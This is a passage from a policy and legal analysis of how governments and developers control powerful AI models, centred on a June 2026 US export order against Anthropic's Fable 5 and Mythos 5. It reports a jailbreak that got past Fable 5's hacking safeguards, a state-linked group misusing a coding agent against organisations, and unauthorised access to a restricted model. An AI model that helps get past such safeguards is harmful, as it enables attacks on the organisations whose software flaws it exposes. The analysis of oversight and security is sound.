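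The Commerce Department can also prohibit transactions in technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order might force American cloud companies to stop offering K3, but it would do much less about people who have a copy on a private server or who live in countries that do not follow the US lead. If one of them uses the model to break into a company's computers, ordinary hacking law applies, but only after the attempt.

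The EU's AI Act applies more directly to published models. It treats offering a model for free download as placing it on the market, and its exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including by requiring a company to withdraw a model. Withdrawal would stop official downloads in the EU, but existing copies would remain.

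China has the most power over Moonshot itself, and could use it before the next release. Chinese companies need government permission to export technologies on a restricted list. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations to that list. It could also add the weights of advanced models, although officials would have to decide whether free publication counts as an export.

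China's existing rules on AI services are less relevant to a private holder, because its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude companies that develop a model without offering it there. Chinese law is stricter about software flaws that people find. Rules in force since 2021 require the makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days. They also forbid anyone to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher might therefore be free to publish a model that is good at finding flaws, but not to send a foreign colleague an undisclosed flaw that it found.

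### How far open models lag behind

In January 2025, BIS judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones because open models had been trained with less computing power and closed developers had not shared their improvements in training methods. By July 2026, ComplexDiscovery was describing a Chinese model as matching top American systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models in-house that open models probably do not match. Even so, a closed model with dangerous hacking abilities may not stay ahead of the best open model for long. Once an open model caught up, an exclusion like the one in ECCN 4E091 would probably exempt the closed model from control too, unless the open model was much more efficient to train.

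The lag also depends on decisions by a few companies. It could grow quickly if Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing their best models, or if the Chinese government prevented them from doing so.

### Do weights behave like encryption software?

The US government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, then relaxed the controls after legal challenges and market pressure weakened its case. Critics of controls on model weights see the same pattern, because people can copy weights easily, foreign companies supply alternatives, and honest exporters bear most of the burden. A control that stops an American company from selling a model does little for security if its foreign customer can download a similar one from China.

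Supporters of open models add that restrictions could damage American industry. In July 2026, 77 companies and organisations signed a letter asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models, as ComplexDiscovery reported. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* compares such models to open-source software, which gave generations of engineers a shared foundation. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the spread of open models because it sells the chips that run them, but the comparison is reasonable, since small companies and outside safety researchers benefit from models they can inspect and change.

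The comparison with encryption is weaker for unpublished weights. A good programmer can write encryption software from a textbook description, but producing a frontier model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months of training, as BIS noted. Withholding the weights therefore denies people something they could not easily make themselves.

Weights are also easier to guard because they are large. A frontier model may take up a terabyte or more, whereas in the 1990s people could print an encryption program in a book. BIS relied on this size in its security conditions for weights stored abroad, which required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. If an interface could leak the whole model in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, closely reviewed set of functions. A one-terabyte model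 would leak in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker who has the weights can use the model without the developer watching, refusing requests or closing the account. Limits on inputs and outputs and checks on customers are therefore no substitute for keeping the weights secure.

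BIS could extend a future control to published weights. It already makes exceptions to the rule that published material is outside the EAR. For example, computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun remain subject to the EAR after someone posts them online. But a similar exception for weights would mainly restrain American developers, while Moonshot could continue to publish from China. American developers would probably challenge the exception as a limit on free speech.

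A narrow control on private transfers of the strongest unpublished weights is easier to justify. It would place little burden on American companies, since they rarely want to sell those weights, but it would still apply to any holder who did. It might keep an advanced hacking model from a foreign buyer until an open model matched it. In the meantime, defenders with access to similar models could find and repair some of the flaws that the buyer would have used.

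## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, using export law to decide who could use two of the company's models, although no customer ever received the weights. Within hours, Anthropic had cut off every customer worldwide.

### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

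At 5:21 pm in Washington that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Until further notice, the company had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement therefore covered even an Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

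Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. When Amodei told him the order meant the company couldn't offer the model, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

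After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

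Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it said when it announced the end of the controls that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, American and foreign, could regain access to Mythos 5.

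### How dangerous was Fable 5?

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but it also develops competing models.

David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the safeguards separating the public model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks considered anything that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. He said the government had acted reluctantly and would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the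 flaw.

Other officials gave different reasons. One told Mills that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could end the order by fixing its safeguards, according to Sacks's account, but it could do little about the government's systems. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

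Anthropic thought the problem was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen the technique reveal only a few simple, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that nobody could yet make a model completely resistant to narrower jailbreaks.

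By the end of the month, Anthropic had better evidence. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that she said they involved prompts for defensive work, not mass exploitation.

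These results make it unlikely that the demonstration itself gave attackers anything new. They don't show how much a more determined user could have obtained with the same technique, which officials would have needed to know. But the government has published no evidence that the technique went further. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts seem to have been less worried than Sacks.

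The two sides may also have been using different tests. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability at all. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second, broader test, since a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. However, that test would cover nearly every frontier model, and the government restricted only Anthropic's.

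The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests from programmers.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. It lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

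Section 4817 fits the subject well, since a model that is unusually good at hacking is plausibly an emerging technology. It also lists informing a person that they need a licence as one form of interim control. The difficulty is that the government is supposed to identify such technologies through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the required process and what he would need to see before lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

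Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary, because is-informed letters don't follow the same process as licence applications. This answer is reasonable for section 744.22, which allows BIS to notify a company directly, but it explains less about how Fable 5 became an emerging technology under section 4817.

Section 744.22 has a quick procedure, but it concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, so a Canadian law firm needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence agency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not say which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

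The government could reply that spies lie about who they are. If Anthropic couldn't distinguish a Canadian lawyer from a Chinese intelligence officer, a ban limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) provides some evidence of the underlying risk, describing a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations. But this argument works only for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use. Anthropic knew who its own employees were and had chosen the organisations that could use Mythos 5.

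### Is using a model an export?

Both legal grounds require an export. When someone in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia and gets an answer, it isn't obvious what has left the United States. The government could say it was controlling the weights, the answers or the use of the model.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the cleanest fit for export law, since they are the actual technology. BIS had taken the same view in ECCN 4E091, where the E stands for technology. But controlling the weights would affect only people who could access the files, chiefly Anthropic's foreign staff, and not its customers. Rozenshtein points out that this could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

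Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their weights. If the models themselves were the controlled items, this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model as one, according to Mondaq (2026). The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify such an item.

A model's outputs reach the customer. If an American engineer emailed a foreign company instructions for making a controlled radar part, the email would be an export, and there seems to be no good reason to exempt the same instructions because a model wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such outputs because the law defines technology by its content, not its author.

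The article describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers for information about several types of weapon and military equipment. An expert judged whether the answers would probably fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for defence items. Every model produced controlled information in at least one category without a jailbreak. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were right, so the test shows that the problem exists but not how much a foreign army would gain.

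On this view, the developer is the exporter because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. It could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering. An answer also would not count as published just because the model is open to the public, since the answer goes to one person.

Developers would find this very difficult to comply with. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. A model would have to classify its own answer and determine the reader's nationality and location. Experts can take hours to do the classification alone.

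Even so, the outputs theory would justify controls only on particular answers. Most requests to Fable 5 had nothing to do with controlled items. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The remaining possibility is that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export, whatever the model outputs. This interpretation is closest to what Lutnick ordered, but the existing rules support it least.

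For a foreigner inside the United States, the EAR's export controls apply only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology to someone. Seeing an item briefly or having potential access to it is not necessarily enough. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers, but not its weights, design or source code.

The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run. It does so even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. Someone who uses a model over the internet has less to work with than someone who has object code, because they don't have a copy of the program.

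How export controls apply to users abroad depends on whether anything controlled leaves the country. Mondaq cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it restricted Anthropic.

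The government's best argument is probably that a competitor with access to a model can distil it, gaining some of its abilities without its weights. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies distil its models. On this argument, the law should treat access as a transfer if it lets someone extract much of what makes a model valuable.

Harvard Law Review is sceptical, because people can also extract source code from object code with enough effort, and the EAR do not treat that possibility as a release. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries, so it might justify limits on customers who send millions of them, but it is a poor reason to stop a Brazilian student from asking for help with an essay.

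The choice of theory makes a large practical difference, as these examples show.

| Who does what | If weights are the export | If outputs are the export | If access is the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US citizen in Ohio asks Fable 5 to check a program | No export | No export | No export |
| A Canadian in Toronto asks the same | No export | Export only if the answer contains controlled technology | Export |
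| A French citizen on a work visa in Chicago asks the same | No export | Deemed export only if the answer contains controlled technology | Deemed export |
| A French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic opens the weights | Deemed export | No export unless the engineer also obtains a controlled answer | Deemed export |

The access theory has its oddest result in the case of the French citizen in Chicago. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that the theory can produce an export even when the user and the model are both inside the United States. Lutnick seems to have adopted this theory in his second letter, since he specifically exempted the foreign employees of approved organisations.

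### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. BIS had supported the bill, but the Senate has yet to pass it. The House would have had little reason to vote for the bill if BIS already had this power. Both Rozenshtein and Mondaq take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access.

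The bill isn't conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. It is stronger evidence alongside the three advisory opinions, since together they suggest that officials and legislators had long understood the law in the same way. In June, BIS departed from that understanding without publishing a new interpretation.

If passed, the Act would settle whether BIS could control remote use of an item, but BIS would still need to make the model a controlled item, either by adding it to its public list or by issuing another letter.

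### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Zvi argues that, on a literal reading of the order, the company could have kept serving customers from American data centres, because it would have been exporting answers and not the models. But he thinks trying this would have been reckless. If a court had disagreed, Anthropic could have faced criminal penalties, and a public fight would have made a settlement harder.

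Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government over the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The American company had employees in Canada and had built its legal software on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and other statutes. It asked the judge to cancel the order and, as The Next Web (2026) reported, planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it.

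Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the doctrine was central when the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February. The doctrine would probably have helped Legion, because controlling who may use commercial AI is a large power to derive from rules about transferring technology.

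But the judge might have refused to hear Legion's main arguments, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court.

The court never decided any of this, because Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers warns that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. The government could send a similar letter at any time, and a judge would have no ruling from this case to follow.

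### Was it the only fast tool available?

The strongest defence of the order is that officials had to act quickly and had few other options. Loveless (2026) makes this case as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious response was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. An unnecessary shutdown of a few weeks is expensive, but the government can reverse it, which it can't do once a weapon has spread.

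Officials lacked a better power, since no federal law let them recall a model and the testing scheme in Trump's executive order of 2 June was voluntary and not due to begin until August. The administration says officials had also asked Anthropic to act voluntarily and that Anthropic refused. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

This explains why Lutnick sent a letter better than why he made it so broad. The 26 June exemptions for approved organisations and Anthropic's staff didn't depend on any new technology. He could have included them from the start, at least for organisations the government already trusted. That would have let some of the people best placed to repair software flaws keep working. Wider access to Fable 5 was harder to preserve, because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

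Because the order was so broad, the organisations that had been using Mythos to search for flaws in their own systems had to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Legion told the court that losing access was making it less viable as a business.

Foreign customers also had a new reason to consider other suppliers. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could run it in any country. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) regard the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model before the shutdown, but the order made the model's availability across borders a stronger selling point.

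The order's secrecy also caused problems. BIS has often sent is-informed letters about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these normally concern sales to particular customers. The letter to Anthropic was private but changed what hundreds of millions of people could use, and the public learned its full wording only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Other developers couldn't tell whether their own models were dangerous enough to be restricted too.

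Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that on 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary scheme. That makes the scheme much less voluntary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that without a common standard, each company may have to negotiate its own terms with the government, and a company already in dispute with the government will have little leverage.

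The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. A judge has since called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (WNYC, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lutnick gave no reasons for the June order and restricted only one company, which made suspicions of bad faith harder to dispel, though the ruling doesn't confirm them.

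The government could have been more open. Mondaq suggests that once BIS knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a control that applies to all developers under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified. Rasser goes further, proposing that Congress create an agency that could review an urgent claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary order, and then justify it in writing within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring.

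Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statute. The disagreement was therefore more about who checks officials' evidence, and how soon, than about whether officials should have an emergency power. In June, nobody outside the government had a formal role in checking that evidence.

### What Anthropic could still do

The order stopped Anthropic's business with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it put few limits on keeping the models or using them internally. Anthropic could keep the weights without a licence, and its American staff could still use both models in-house, for example to write code or look for flaws in other software. Lutnick did not require the company to delete anything, submit to an inspection or tighten its security.

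Anthropic could also continue training. The letter named two models, so the government would probably have needed another letter to restrict a stronger successor. The two sides might have argued over whether the original letter covered a lightly altered copy of Mythos 5 under a new name, but only if Anthropic had offered the copy to a foreigner.

The order also did not cover the model's findings. If an American bank had used Mythos 5 to list the flaws in its systems before 12 June, it still had the list. A dangerous finding might count as controlled technology under the outputs theory, but BIS would have had to establish that separately.

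The order affected in-house use mainly through foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the companies' engineers. This is probably an overestimate, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban did not cover. The ban could still have disrupted research at a large company, but it would not have affected a small holder with only American staff.

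Anthropic had to cut off its American customers because it didn't know which of its users were American. A company that sold access to ten American firms and checked the nationality of each employee who logged in might have avoided a shutdown.

The order also depended on Anthropic having put Fable 5 on sale, which let Amazon's researchers test it. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own use, it would have had the same abilities but no public safeguards to break, so Amazon would have had no jailbreak to report.

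## Custody of Claude Mythos: who holds the model and who decides on access

A company with a dangerous model can give access only to a few chosen users, a middle course between keeping it in-house and putting it on sale. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, two months before the export order. It kept the weights and let selected organisations use the model to search for flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

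Some accounts confuse Mythos Preview with the model named in Lutnick's letter. The law firm HSF Kramer, for instance, calls the April model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5 as a later update to Mythos Preview, followed by Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

### Whom Anthropic admitted

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

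On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet the company's security requirements, and that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic. For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic both wrote and applied them, and a hospital it turned down had no legal right to appeal.

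By December, security teams and life scientists could apply for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, at about a third of the original price. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some security customers already had agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data, and they can keep those agreements until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors for misuse inside the customer's own storage. Until then, Anthropic is probably less likely to detect past misuse by these customers.

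### What the partners found

In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

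Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. It found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Anthropic and six independent security firms then checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine.

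Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, and they had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

Anthropic therefore held a large stock of dangerous findings as well as a dangerous model. By its own count, it knew of nearly 1,300 serious flaws in open-source software with no public fix, although maintainers may have repaired some quietly. Its partners had their own lists. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears, but this is company policy, not a legal duty.

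The stock of flaws is more worrying because Anthropic cannot count on being the only company able to find them. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* suggests that Anthropic had already lost part of its lead. Security researchers said a new model from Z.ai could match the latest American models at finding bugs, though it was behind on other tasks. Careful custody of Mythos gave defenders a head start, but for some kinds of flaw it may have lasted only a couple of months.

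### Four separate questions

"Who controls Mythos?" has no single answer, because custody involves at least four decisions and different organisations can make them.

| Question | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights? | Anthropic, probably with copies on cloud companies' machines | The same |
| Who secures them? | Anthropic and its cloud suppliers | The same, with restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models |
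| Who approves users? | Anthropic | Anthropic, with an informal say for the US government |
| Who may inspect? | Testers whom Anthropic invites, including government institutes | The same, plus outside evaluators working inside the company |

A company can hold a model's weights without fully controlling who uses the model. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission, partly through a contractor's access, although Anthropic still had the weights.

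Most of the government's influence has been over the approval of users. The weights have stayed with Anthropic throughout, even during the export order.

### How the government gained a say

White House officials were seeking wider access to Mythos for themselves when Amodei visited on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Within two weeks they were also trying to limit access for others. Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120, but officials objected on grounds of security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint".

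No statute obliged the company to wait. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) found no convincing law that would let the president compel developers to submit models for vetting. The best candidate was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government prioritize its own orders and collect information from industry. They thought it was a poor fit because vetting a commercial model has little to do with producing goods for national defence. They recommended a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks instead.

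Anthropic nevertheless held talks with officials for several weeks, then admitted about 150 organisations, twice as many as it had first proposed. The government's objection seems to have changed the timing of the expansion, and perhaps which organisations were included, without stopping it.

Trump signed his executive order on the day Anthropic announced that expansion. The order offers the government up to 30 days' early access to a covered frontier model and lets officials help the developer choose which trusted partners get it next. A classified set of hacking tests determines which models are covered. If Anthropic had followed this procedure in April, officials would have had Mythos Preview a month before Apple did and would have helped decide whether Apple got it.

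R&D World notes that the review period had come down from 90 days to 30, and cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. Thirty days is more than half that gap, and a 90-day review would often have lasted longer than the model remained the company's best.

The framework was still unfinished when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 in late June, two weeks after the export letter to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked for a restricted launch, the first time the government had asked this of an American AI company before a release. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had expected to stagger the launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had not expected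 the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20. The company complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from government leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The order had put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered, and neither official runs that agency.

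### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At a meeting on 4 August, officials showed the final text to selected companies but would not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

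Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the text does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. These terms seem to implement the order's requirements for confidentiality and protection against insiders while the government has access. They probably do little to protect the weights before or after the review.

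The framework expressly excludes open models once developers have released them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release, not early versions, so a developer that never plans a release has no obvious time to submit one. Companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out too. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that firms outside the briefings may not opt in because they know too little about the scheme.

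There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The need to keep the procedure secret is less clear, because a company gains no hacking ability from knowing how many days a review takes, who conducts it or how to object to the result.

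### Licensing in fact or a voluntary scheme?

The White House maintains that the scheme is voluntary. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official calling it "the voluntary framework" when announcing its completion. The order also disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, argues that the label is misleading. The think tank accepts that no single step created a licence, but says the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early, and decides when the public can have it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic in June. It also worries that, without published rules, officials could secretly favour one political party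 by giving it early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company whose competitor the president's family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting either.

For a large American company that wants to release a strong closed model, the think tank's description is probably right. OpenAI waited for approval, and Anthropic had already seen the consequences of a dispute with the government. VandeHei's report that the administration rejected or pulled back several models also supports this, and he compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He also thought the cooperation over encryption looked like smart, proactive governance. He did not name the rejected models or say whether any developer had tried to refuse, which would be the best test of how voluntary the scheme is.

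Companies have the burdens of a licensing system without its usual protections. A person refused a shotgun certificate in England can see the statutory criteria and appeal to a court, whereas an AI developer may not know what threshold its model crossed. The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep its power to intervene, and concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

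Nobody has reported that the government required Anthropic to get approval to keep Mythos on its own servers.

### How well companies guard the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale for the security of model weights in 2024. Level 1 security can stop amateurs, and level 2 can stop professional hackers who put modest effort into many targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, level 4 is meant to stop routine operations by the leading state intelligence services, and level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

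Anthropic and OpenAI are at level 3 or slightly below it, according to two people familiar with security assessments who spoke to the Financial Times in December 2026. This means the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

The sources for the exact rating are anonymous, but Anthropic has said much the same. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that the two companies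 were "not even fully" at level 3.

Moving up the scale is slow and expensive. Rosen's list of improvements includes cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more closely and restricting what employees can see. Each makes research harder, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. Isolation also conflicts with selling access, because a model that 200 organisations use over the internet has to be connected to it. The company can still restrict access to the weights to a narrow, closely monitored interface.

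Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to protect its weights better, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing some outside software with its own. The number of fixes is encouraging, but it is also alarming because the issues existed while the company already held Mythos.

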